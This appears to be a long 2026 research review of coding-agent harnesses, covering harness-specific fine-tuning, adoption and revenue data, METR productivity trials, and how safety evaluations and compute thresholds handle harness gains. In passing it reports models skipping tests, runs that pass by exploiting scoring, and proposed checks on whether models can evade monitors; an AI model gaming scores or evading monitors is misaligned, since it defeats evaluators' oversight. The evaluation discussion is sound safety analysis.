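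| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, mainly because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool calls. Across harnesses, the base models' scores varied by 14 and 21 points, while the fine-tuned models' scores varied by 28 to 44. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models dependent on a particular harness.

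The drops in raw points exaggerate this effect because the base models started with lower scores. Between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B lost 72 percent of its score, a larger share than any of the three models built on it. Only the Nebius model lost a larger share than its base, 59 percent compared with 44 percent. Fine-tuning also raised the score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and harness. The table shows more clearly that the benefit of training can depend on the harness. Training raised the Nebius model's score by 24.5 points in OpenHands and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent.

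Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that models mainly learn a harness's way of planning. They fine-tuned another model on 576 successful Claude Code runs, each of which began with a written plan. When they tested the model without a planning step, its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They take this as evidence that the model learned a transferable planning skill, but the gains were much smaller in the other two harnesses. They also did not compare the results with training on successful runs that lacked plans.

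Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, varied the harness separately in training and testing. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model in a simple harness based on mini-SWE-agent. In a second training run, GPT-5.6 Sol read the model's attempts and kept improving the harness. For example, when the model began to skip tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made the patch-preparation tool run the related tests automatically. The table shows pass rates in percent, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench.

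| | Tested in the simple harness | Tested in the improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the simple harness | 38.3 | 41.5 |
| Trained as the harness improved | 39.1 | 44.9 |

Changing both the harness and the training adds 6.6 points. The harness adds 3.2 points if it is changed first and 5.7 if the training is changed first, and the difference between these two gains is statistically significant. Training with the better harness didn't hurt performance with the simple one. But Tang, Tao and colleagues trained each version only once, and they don't know whether larger models would benefit as much.

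Some developers train a model in many harnesses so that it doesn't depend on one. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in a single harness can come to rely on how that harness arranges the history or on its rule for stopping. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi built many small harnesses by recombining simple parts. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the harness into five components and organises the variation around harnesses that differ in just one component.

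Evidence that training a model for particular harnesses works is limited. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on attempts recorded in four harnesses. Scores in those four rose by less than a point on average, and scores in a fifth harness barely changed. The gap between the best and worst of the four was 7.1 points. But Qwen3-8B solved only 2 to 9 percent of the tasks, so it had few successes to learn from, and a stronger model might gain much more. Du and colleagues compared a KAT-Coder model with the model it was built on and found gains of 3.4 points in Claude Code and 4.2 in OpenCode, but a loss of 0.4 in OpenHands.

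### Training the weights and the harness in turn

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, alternate between improving the model and improving the harness:

1. The model attempts each training question eight times in the current harness, and the researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that a checker accepts.
2. With the weights frozen, Meta-Harness searches for a better harness for six rounds, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing three candidates per round.
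3. The cycle starts again with the new model and the new harness.

They tested this on question answering with a search tool, competition mathematics and chess puzzles, using Qwen models with 2 or 4 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| What changes | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Weights only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
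| Weights and prompts, in turn | 35.3 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| All the weight training, then all the harness search | 43.0 | 15.6 | not tested |
| Weights and harness, in turn (WHALE) | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

On the search questions, changing the harness worked as well as training and needed only 6 percent as many attempts by the model, not counting the work done by Opus. But the starting harness was poor and easy to improve, because it returned only one passage of at most 200 tokens per search.

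In mathematics, harness search alone barely helped. The untrained model hit the length limit on 96 percent of its answers, and no new harness could prevent this. Training cut the rate to 31 percent. After brief training, harness search also began to help.

Alternating between training and search also beat doing all the training first. This is the fairest comparison in the table, because both approaches could use the full budget for training and for search. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that training first does worse because long training fits the model too closely to a harness that the search then replaces. All the figures are somewhat too high, since each is the best score a method reached on the test questions, and the mathematics test had only 60 problems. None of the tasks involved working on a codebase.

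### Whether harnesses will shrink or grow

One view is that harnesses will get simpler as models learn to do what the harness now does. Thangarajah and colleagues write that "as model capability grows, scaffold complexity matters less", and cite mini-SWE-agent's success with a strong model. On this view, much of a harness makes up for a model's weaknesses, and once training removes a weakness, the part that made up for it only adds cost or gets in the way. For example, in its guide, OpenAI tells developers who adopt its Codex models to delete any prompt that asks for a plan at the start, because such prompts can make the model stop before the work is done.

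An experiment by Tang, Tao and colleagues supports this. During training, they gave the model short explanations of when and why a repair strategy works, then removed them for the test. In the simple harness, the model still scored 3.0 points higher than one trained without explanations on twice as many attempts. Hints that named the exact code to change lowered the score by 2.6 points, probably because the model no longer had to find the code itself.

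Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to remain at least as important as they are now. They argue that companies will use more computation to improve harnesses, and that longer tasks will require complicated combinations of models. Michael Bolin of OpenAI takes a position in between, telling Turing Post that the model will "dominate the experience" but there is "still a lot of room for innovation in the harness".

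Strong models can still benefit from a better harness. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), an automatically improved harness raised Kimi K3's score on new planning tasks from 40.2 to 45.1 and cut the average number of steps from 23 to 10. Differences between harnesses that don't appear on short tasks may also appear on longer ones, as they did for Claude Opus 5.5 in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests.

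Both views may be right about different parts of the harness. A model can learn to act on written advice about how to work without seeing it, but tools and automatic checks act outside the model. When Tang, Tao and colleagues removed the tools and checks from the model that had trained with them, it lost 4.7 to 7.7 points. Composer 2 has learned to write good summaries, but a harness still has to start each new call with the summary in place. Planning prompts and reminders therefore seem likely to disappear sooner than test runners, permissions and stored history.

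### Who gains from designing both

Gundlach and colleagues argue that co-design will probably concentrate the AI industry. A company that owns both parts can train its model in its harness and adjust the harness to the model, while outsiders can do only one of these. The model may then work less well in other harnesses, so independent harness developers' products could even get worse when a new model comes out. They compare this to Apple favoring its own apps in its App Store. They also suspect that good harnesses help expensive models most, which would favor companies that can afford to train them.

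They acknowledge that harnesses could instead help a cheap model compete with an expensive one, if good harnesses are cheap to build. Harness code is also becoming easier to obtain. According to rickhigh's *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek have both published theirs under open licences. Outsiders can also train a model for a rival's harness without having the code, as Du and colleagues did when they trained Qwen in Claude Code by intercepting its calls to the model.

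So far, the evidence for a large advantage is weak. In the controlled comparisons described earlier, models did not consistently do better in their makers' harnesses. Cursor has shown that a company can design both the model and the harness without training a model from scratch, though it needed an open model with a trillion parameters and computing centres in several regions. A small harness developer that relies on Claude or GPT can't do the same, because it has no access to the weights.

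## How fast coding agents have spread: usage data, surveys and developer trials

Between February 2025 and October 2026, coding agents went from research previews to products with tens of millions of weekly users. There is less evidence that they help developers get more done. In a randomised trial from early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The 2026 follow-up suggests a speed-up, but its size is very uncertain. Neither the adoption figures nor the trials show how much a better harness contributed, because users usually got a new harness and a new model at about the same time.

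### Users of Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI often publishes user numbers for Codex. The table combines figures from its June 2026 announcement, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, with figures from Chinese technology reports, most of which trace back to OpenAI staff.

| Date in 2026 | Active users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 600,000 | Codex |
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex |
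| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 16 July | 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 August | 20 million | probably both |
| Mid-October | over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The starting figure comes from 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), and the newest from 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). The 虎嗅 article describes Codex's first year as a failure. OpenAI had treated it as a research project, and it worked poorly on Windows.

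The later numbers include many people who don't program. On 9 July OpenAI moved the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. It has since reported combined numbers for the two products. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained at the time that OpenAI had not explained what counts as an active user or revealed how many of the new users were ChatGPT customers who had triggered an agent feature for the first time. In June, before these changes, about 20 percent of Codex users were already knowledge workers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. The 40 million is therefore an upper limit on Codex users, and the number who program with it must be lower.

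OpenAI also loosened usage limits while Codex's user count was rising. When it reached 6 million users, it reset everyone's usage allowance and suspended the cap on usage per five-hour period. It reset allowances again at 7 and 8 million. Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent within hours of the 7 million announcement, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Some of the growth in both products may have come more from these offers than from improvements in the software.

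Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since 1 January, but it had not disclosed how many there were, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research*. The June article in 虎嗅 put Codex at less than a quarter of Claude Code's size in the first quarter of 2026.

By August, Claude Code was growing more slowly than Codex. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites figures from the data company TickerTrends that show growth of 5.2 percent for Claude Code and 20.8 percent for Codex over the four weeks to 10 August. OpenAI's own count for Codex rose from about 8 million to more than 10 million in that period, or at least 25 percent, so TickerTrends was probably measuring something slightly different. The article suggests that Claude Code had already won over most of the developers who were easy to convert.

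Adoption is highest inside the companies that make the agents. OpenAI reports in a paper that 98% of its employees now use Codex agents, and that use by people who aren't developers has increased 137-fold. Constantin (2026) points out that every number in the paper comes from OpenAI. The company's staff have free access and good reason to try the product, so they are a poor guide to other workplaces.

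### Revenue

In February 2026 Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, at over $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. The August article in 虎嗅 gives later figures of over $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June, but doesn't name a source.

The firmest numbers are for Anthropic as a whole. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), which summarises the filing for the company's stock-market listing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, from an amended filing in November. By the end of October, run-rate revenue was about $81 billion, according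 to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

These totals include chat subscriptions and direct access to the models. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion by the end of July, so if the $14 billion estimate for June is right, Claude Code supplied somewhat more than a fifth of the company's revenue. That share understates how much of Anthropic's income comes from coding agents, because a developer who runs Claude in OpenCode pays for access to the model, and that money doesn't count as Claude Code revenue.

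Revenue is also a poor measure of work done. Usage-based sales made up 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. With this pricing, a harness that sends more tokens brings in more money for the same result, so revenue from wasteful harnesses could be mistaken for rapid adoption. In Liu and Han's experiments, the most expensive harness cost up to four times as much as the cheapest with the same model, while success rates were similar.

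Better models can also reduce revenue. According to Anthropic's filing, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5 (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer who switched would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount.

Revenue also doesn't measure how many people use the product. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so decisions at a few companies can change the total substantially.

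### Commits, instruction files and skills

GitHub commits show more directly what agents produce, though only in public repositories. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic cited an analysis estimating that Claude Code wrote 4 percent of all public commits on GitHub, double its share a month earlier.

That estimate leaves out private repositories, where companies keep much of their code, and every agent other than Claude Code. It can also miss Claude Code's work if developers commit it under their own names. But a commit can be a one-line correction or a new program, and an agent may split the same work into more commits than a person would, so the share of commits can rise without any increase in useful code.

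The estimate is also ten months old and predates most of Codex's growth. Extrapolating from it would be unwise, because if the share had kept doubling every month, it would have passed 100 percent in less than five months.

The counts given earlier, of over 60,000 open-source repositories with an AGENTS.md file and 767,430 skill folders, roughly indicate how many projects have been set up for agents. They aren't comparable, because one repository can hold hundreds of skills. Both also count files whether or not anyone uses them, including any AGENTS.md that a developer generated with one command and never opened again.

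The broadest survey of what open-source harnesses contain is Zaninotto's *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (2026), from the software company Marmelab. Zaninotto audited 246 repositories, each either a self-described harness or a popular project containing one. He sorted them by kind and counted the files in each one's `.claude/` folder, where Claude Code looks for a project's settings and skills. Of the 28 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), ten are standalone agents, nine are collections of material such as skills, eight are building blocks such as memory add-ons, and one is an orchestrator, which coordinates agents.

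Ten of those 28 have files in `.claude/`, with 67 in AutoGPT and three in Anthropic's own Claude Code repository. Developers of projects without such a folder may still use agents, since Codex and OpenCode users keep their instructions elsewhere. The categories are also loose. Zaninotto lists Hermes as a collection, while Barbaste and colleagues analysed it as a complete coding agent. Zaninotto selected repositories because they were harnesses, so his audit can't be used to estimate how common such files are in ordinary software projects.

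### What developers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI tools had affected their work. Half regularly used Claude Code. On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months, which is consistent with most adoption happening after the middle of 2025.

METR asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value when people take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

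Answers to the three questions about value were less consistent than they should have been. One question asked how long the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The third asked what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. METR expected the answers about time and the fraction of value to match, but they differed noticeably, so at least some respondents were guessing.

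There are other reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI tools may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know how unreliable such estimates have been, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at the seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

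Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around that time, METR was running an experiment in which AI made developers slower. Both results could be right, since the people and the questions were different, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the survey's estimate for 2026.

### The 2025 trial and its follow-up

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. Each developer supplied tasks from their own to-do list, dividing large jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, METR then chose at random whether the developer could use any AI tools, such as the code editor Cursor, or none.

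Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers did not notice the slowdown, and their estimates of AI's effect on their time were too favorable by about 40 percentage points on average.

The trial was a good test of the tools of its time, on code that the developers knew well. It is weak evidence about coding agents in late 2026, because Claude Code had only just appeared as a research preview when the trial began, and Codex CLI came out halfway through.

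METR started a second trial in August 2025, when developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) published these results, where a negative number means that tasks took less time when AI was allowed:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
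| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers' result suggests a real change since early 2025, because its interval barely overlaps the earlier one. But the intervals for both new results include zero, and METR considers the results a poor guide to the true effect. The experiment has become hard to run because so many developers now prefer to work with AI.

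Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. At least one developer had done the same in the original trial.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25 percent. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, and the trial measures a saving of only about 8 percent.

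Other problems have a less predictable effect. Developers who start an agent and work on something else while it runs find it hard to report how long either task took. Some said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in the code itself or in how many tests they wrote, so the times aren't always comparable. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

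METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. That seems fair, because selection effects most likely make the measured benefit too small, and the experiment can't show whether the true time saving was 10 percent or 50 percent.

This problem has no simple fix. METR could assign each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks, which would leave less room for holding back particular ones. But even more people would then refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would prevent withholding, but the trial would then test work that the developers hadn't chosen themselves.

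### Time savings in seven people's transcripts

Records of ordinary work avoid the need for anyone to give up AI. In a separate study, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. It calculated a time savings factor for each person,

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

To measure the time with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several sessions. For the time without AI, METR had one model summarise each transcript and another estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded.

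The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as soft upper limits on how much more productive each person became.

The estimates of time without AI were probably too high. METR could check them against only 34 human estimates, and the model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three, usually too high. The model counted a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also estimated how long a general software engineer would take, although these staff members mostly work on things they know well.

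People also use agents for work they wouldn't have done by hand. METR looked at eight pull requests from one staff member and found that such work made up about 47 percent of the estimated time. If the person's factor were 4 and this extra work were worth nothing, the factor for work they would have done anyway would be 2.1. The real value lies between 2.1 and 4.

The overall gain also depends on how much of the working day is spent coding. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours with a factor of 4 and spends the other four in meetings. The coding is worth 16 hours and the meetings 4, so the day contains 20 hours of work instead of 8, an overall gain of a factor of 2.5.

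The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel could explain part of the difference, since one person can then cover several tasks in the same ten minutes. But that person might also have chosen easier or less important tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that parallel agents work better. METR's randomised trials could have missed any gain from running agents in parallel, because developers in them were supposed to complete one task at a time.

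### Why these data don't separate the harness from the model

User counts and time savings measure the whole product, including its price and how people use it. In real use, the harness and the model rarely change one at a time.

OpenAI changed both Codex's model and the software around it as usage grew. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex and a desktop app that lets users manage several agents. In the spring it added computer control and support for a million tokens of context, and moved Codex to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 arrived on 9 July, the same day that Codex moved into ChatGPT. Codex's users rose from 5 million to 9 million between early June and the middle of July, but those totals can't separate the effects of a better model, a more convenient app and access to ChatGPT's much larger audience.

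A few days after the July launch, OpenAI changed the product without replacing the model. It cut the context window in Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger limit had caused unexpected charges, according to 董. The number of users kept rising, but OpenAI was also resetting usage limits that week and had reversed an experiment with how hard the model reasoned. Also, a smaller window mainly affects long tasks, and someone whose long task fails still counts as an active user.

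Claude Cowork is a better example of how the software around a model can affect how many people use it. Anthropic released it in January 2026 as an agent for office work that hides the underlying code from the user. Anthropic said in its filing, as Rijo reports, that early adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". People who could already have used a Claude model in Claude Code evidently wanted it in another form. The comparison with Claude Code's launch is weaker evidence, since Cowork started almost a year later, with better models and a better-known company behind it. Higher adoption also doesn't show that Cowork can solve harder tasks.

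Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the slowdown to the models, saying that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, a popular harness did not keep customers from noticing a weaker model. However, he also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, and the revenue figure covers all of Anthropic's products. Claude Code also changed during those months through frequent releases.

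METR's trials have the same problem. Ten developers took part in both, which removes some of the differences between people. But by the second trial they had newer models, agents that could work longer without help, and months more practice. Any of these could have turned a slowdown into a speed-up.

A trial could isolate the harness's effect by giving every developer the same model and randomly assigning a harness to each task. Nobody would have to work without AI, so developers would have less reason to refuse to take part or to hold back tasks. The main obstacle would be recruiting enough developers. The confidence interval for METR's 47 new developers is 24 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 6 points. Detecting a 5-point difference between two harnesses four times out of five would require a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the harness trial were equally noisy,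 it would need about twelve times as much data, or more than 500 developers.

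## How evaluators and lawmakers account for the harness

Developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Each result holds for the harness they used. After release, other people can build a better harness, which may let the same model do things it could not do in the test.

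Many people can build a new harness because it requires no model training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $30 million to $90 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. Their examples from 2023 include an agent that researched a person online and drafted a phishing email (with several critical mistakes) and one that connected a model to robotic hardware for making chemicals.

For evaluators, using a poor harness may be a bigger risk than someone later building an excellent one. In the controlled experiments, a capable model's scores usually differed by only a few points between well-made harnesses, but one harness scored 54 points lower with a minimal adapter. An evaluator who made that mistake in a safety test could pass a dangerous model.

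### A safety buffer, worked through

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also propose a safety buffer, so that protective measures take effect before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. A developer can create the buffer by lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks the model has to pass to trigger these measures. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time and set the threshold at half of the tasks.

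Suppose a test has ten tasks, and a model that passes five of them needs extra protection. The success rates below are invented. The later harness multiplies the odds of success on every task by four.

| Task | Success rate now (%) | Success rate in the later harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 97 |
| 2 | 70 | 90 |
| 3 | 55 | 83 |
| 4 | 30 | 63 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 6 | 15 | 41 |
| 7 | 5 | 17 |
| 8–10 | 0 | 0 |

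With a pass mark of 50 percent, the model passes three tasks now and five in the later harness, so it crosses the threshold after release with no change to its weights. If the pass mark is 10 percent instead, the model already passes six tasks, so the developer adds the protection before anyone builds the later harness.

Lowering the pass mark from 50 to 10 percent allows for a ninefold increase in the odds of success. That is enough to cover the full range for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 58.0 to 81.8 percent, which is about a 3.3-fold increase in the odds. It is not enough for o4-mini, whose score on SWE-bench Verified Mini rose from 6 to 54 percent between two harnesses, an 18-fold increase. These ratios are for whole benchmarks, and the odds on a single task can change by more.

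With a buffer of this kind, evaluators still get no warning about tasks the model always fails. The model always failed the HotpotQA question about a film's producer until the harness changed. If a model fails a dangerous task only because it lacks a tool, the evaluator has to supply the tool to find that out.

A low pass mark also requires many attempts. METR makes six per task. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 10 percent, all six would fail about 53 percent of the time, and it would take 22 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

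Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller buffer if they monitored how customers use a model and cut off risky enhancements. This works only while the model runs on the developer's servers. The case for a large buffer is strongest when the weights are public or stolen, because nobody can then cut off enhancements. The right size is mostly a guess, since nobody has established how far harness gains add up or where they stop.

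### How METR picks a harness

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a harness separately for each new model. It first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, where it picks a harness (such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex) and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a larger, separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether any run passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

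Choosing a harness on one set of tasks and measuring on another avoids the selection bias of the harness searches. The best harness also seems to differ between models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports preliminary measurements in which Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so using the same harness for both could have understated one model's performance.

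The result still comes from the best of a few existing harnesses. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex, and earlier trials with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed no major improvement either. But it expects that small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, would moderately improve agents in both products. For the strongest models, the tasks are now a bigger problem than the harness. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

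### What safety frameworks and the EU code require

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers' safety frameworks as guidelines in which a company names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. The main frameworks also address how hard a company should try to bring out those capabilities.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to testing with the best available scaffolds, on a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, for the same reason that Davidson and colleagues do. Under Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, testers were to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. The policy also called for a new assessment after six months of improvements in such methods, even if the model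 had not changed much. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the improvements. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, testers also equip the model with scaffolding, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to test a model with the same skill as the people who might misuse it, and with tools and scaffolding equivalent to those it will have in use. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a "safety margin" for capability gains after the assessment and for the chance that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do.

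None of these documents sets a number for the margin or names a minimum harness. Two companies could put very different amounts of effort into following the same rule, and an outsider could see the difference only if both published their harnesses and token budgets.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers need a simple way to decide which models a law covers, and several laws use training compute. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training a model for a particular harness therefore adds to the count, but building a better harness around fixed weights does not, because it involves no training.

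By a rough calculation, a harness search uses far less computing than the California threshold. Meta-Harness typically tested about 60 harnesses, and one evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens of records, for a total of up to 600 million tokens. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, processing those tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a millionth of the threshold. Resending the history at every step would raise the figure, but a hundredfold increase would still leave it at about a ten-thousandth.

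Davidson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that rules for large training runs need to be combined with rules for deployment and for enhancements made after training. The EU's AI Act does this in part. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. However, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Building a new harness involves no training, so it does not meet that test.

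Training compute has also become a weaker guide to the capability of the models themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that McCandlish later confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations.

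David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed 10²⁵-FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakens the second objection because some leading models evidently needed far less than 10²⁷ FLOPs. A lower threshold would cover more models, but a better harness would still not change any model's FLOP count.

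### Pretraining loss and other measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which is the error a model makes when it predicts text, before it undergoes reinforcement learning. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's own list of the proposal's weaknesses includes advances outside pretraining.

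In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists nearly the same loss for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines benchmark results. It lists a lower loss for GPT-4.5, about 0.876, but a score of only 137. A limit on loss alone would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

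Kaplan's examples concern training, but the argument is even stronger for a harness, which doesn't change the loss. He would combine a capability index with checks on whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would reflect a harness gain only if evaluators ran its benchmarks in the better harness. The measure of research speed would include such gains automatically, because a company's researchers use its models in whatever harness works best for them.

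### One harness for all models, or every model in every harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that scores on long tasks can't fairly compare models unless readers know which harness produced them. It asks that every benchmark entry include a "Harness Card" listing details such as tools, context rules, step limits, retries, checks and permissions. For comparing models, it accepts either a locked-harness design, in which every model runs in the same harness, or a factorial design, in which every model runs in every harness. With a factorial design, the evaluator also reports how much scores vary with the model and with the harness, and how often the ranking changes. The smallest factorial design has two models and two harnesses.

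They demonstrated the second design with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination. The minimal harness had no context compression, retries or checks. The full one had all of these and could also return to an earlier state when something went wrong. Pass rates in percent were:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
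| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

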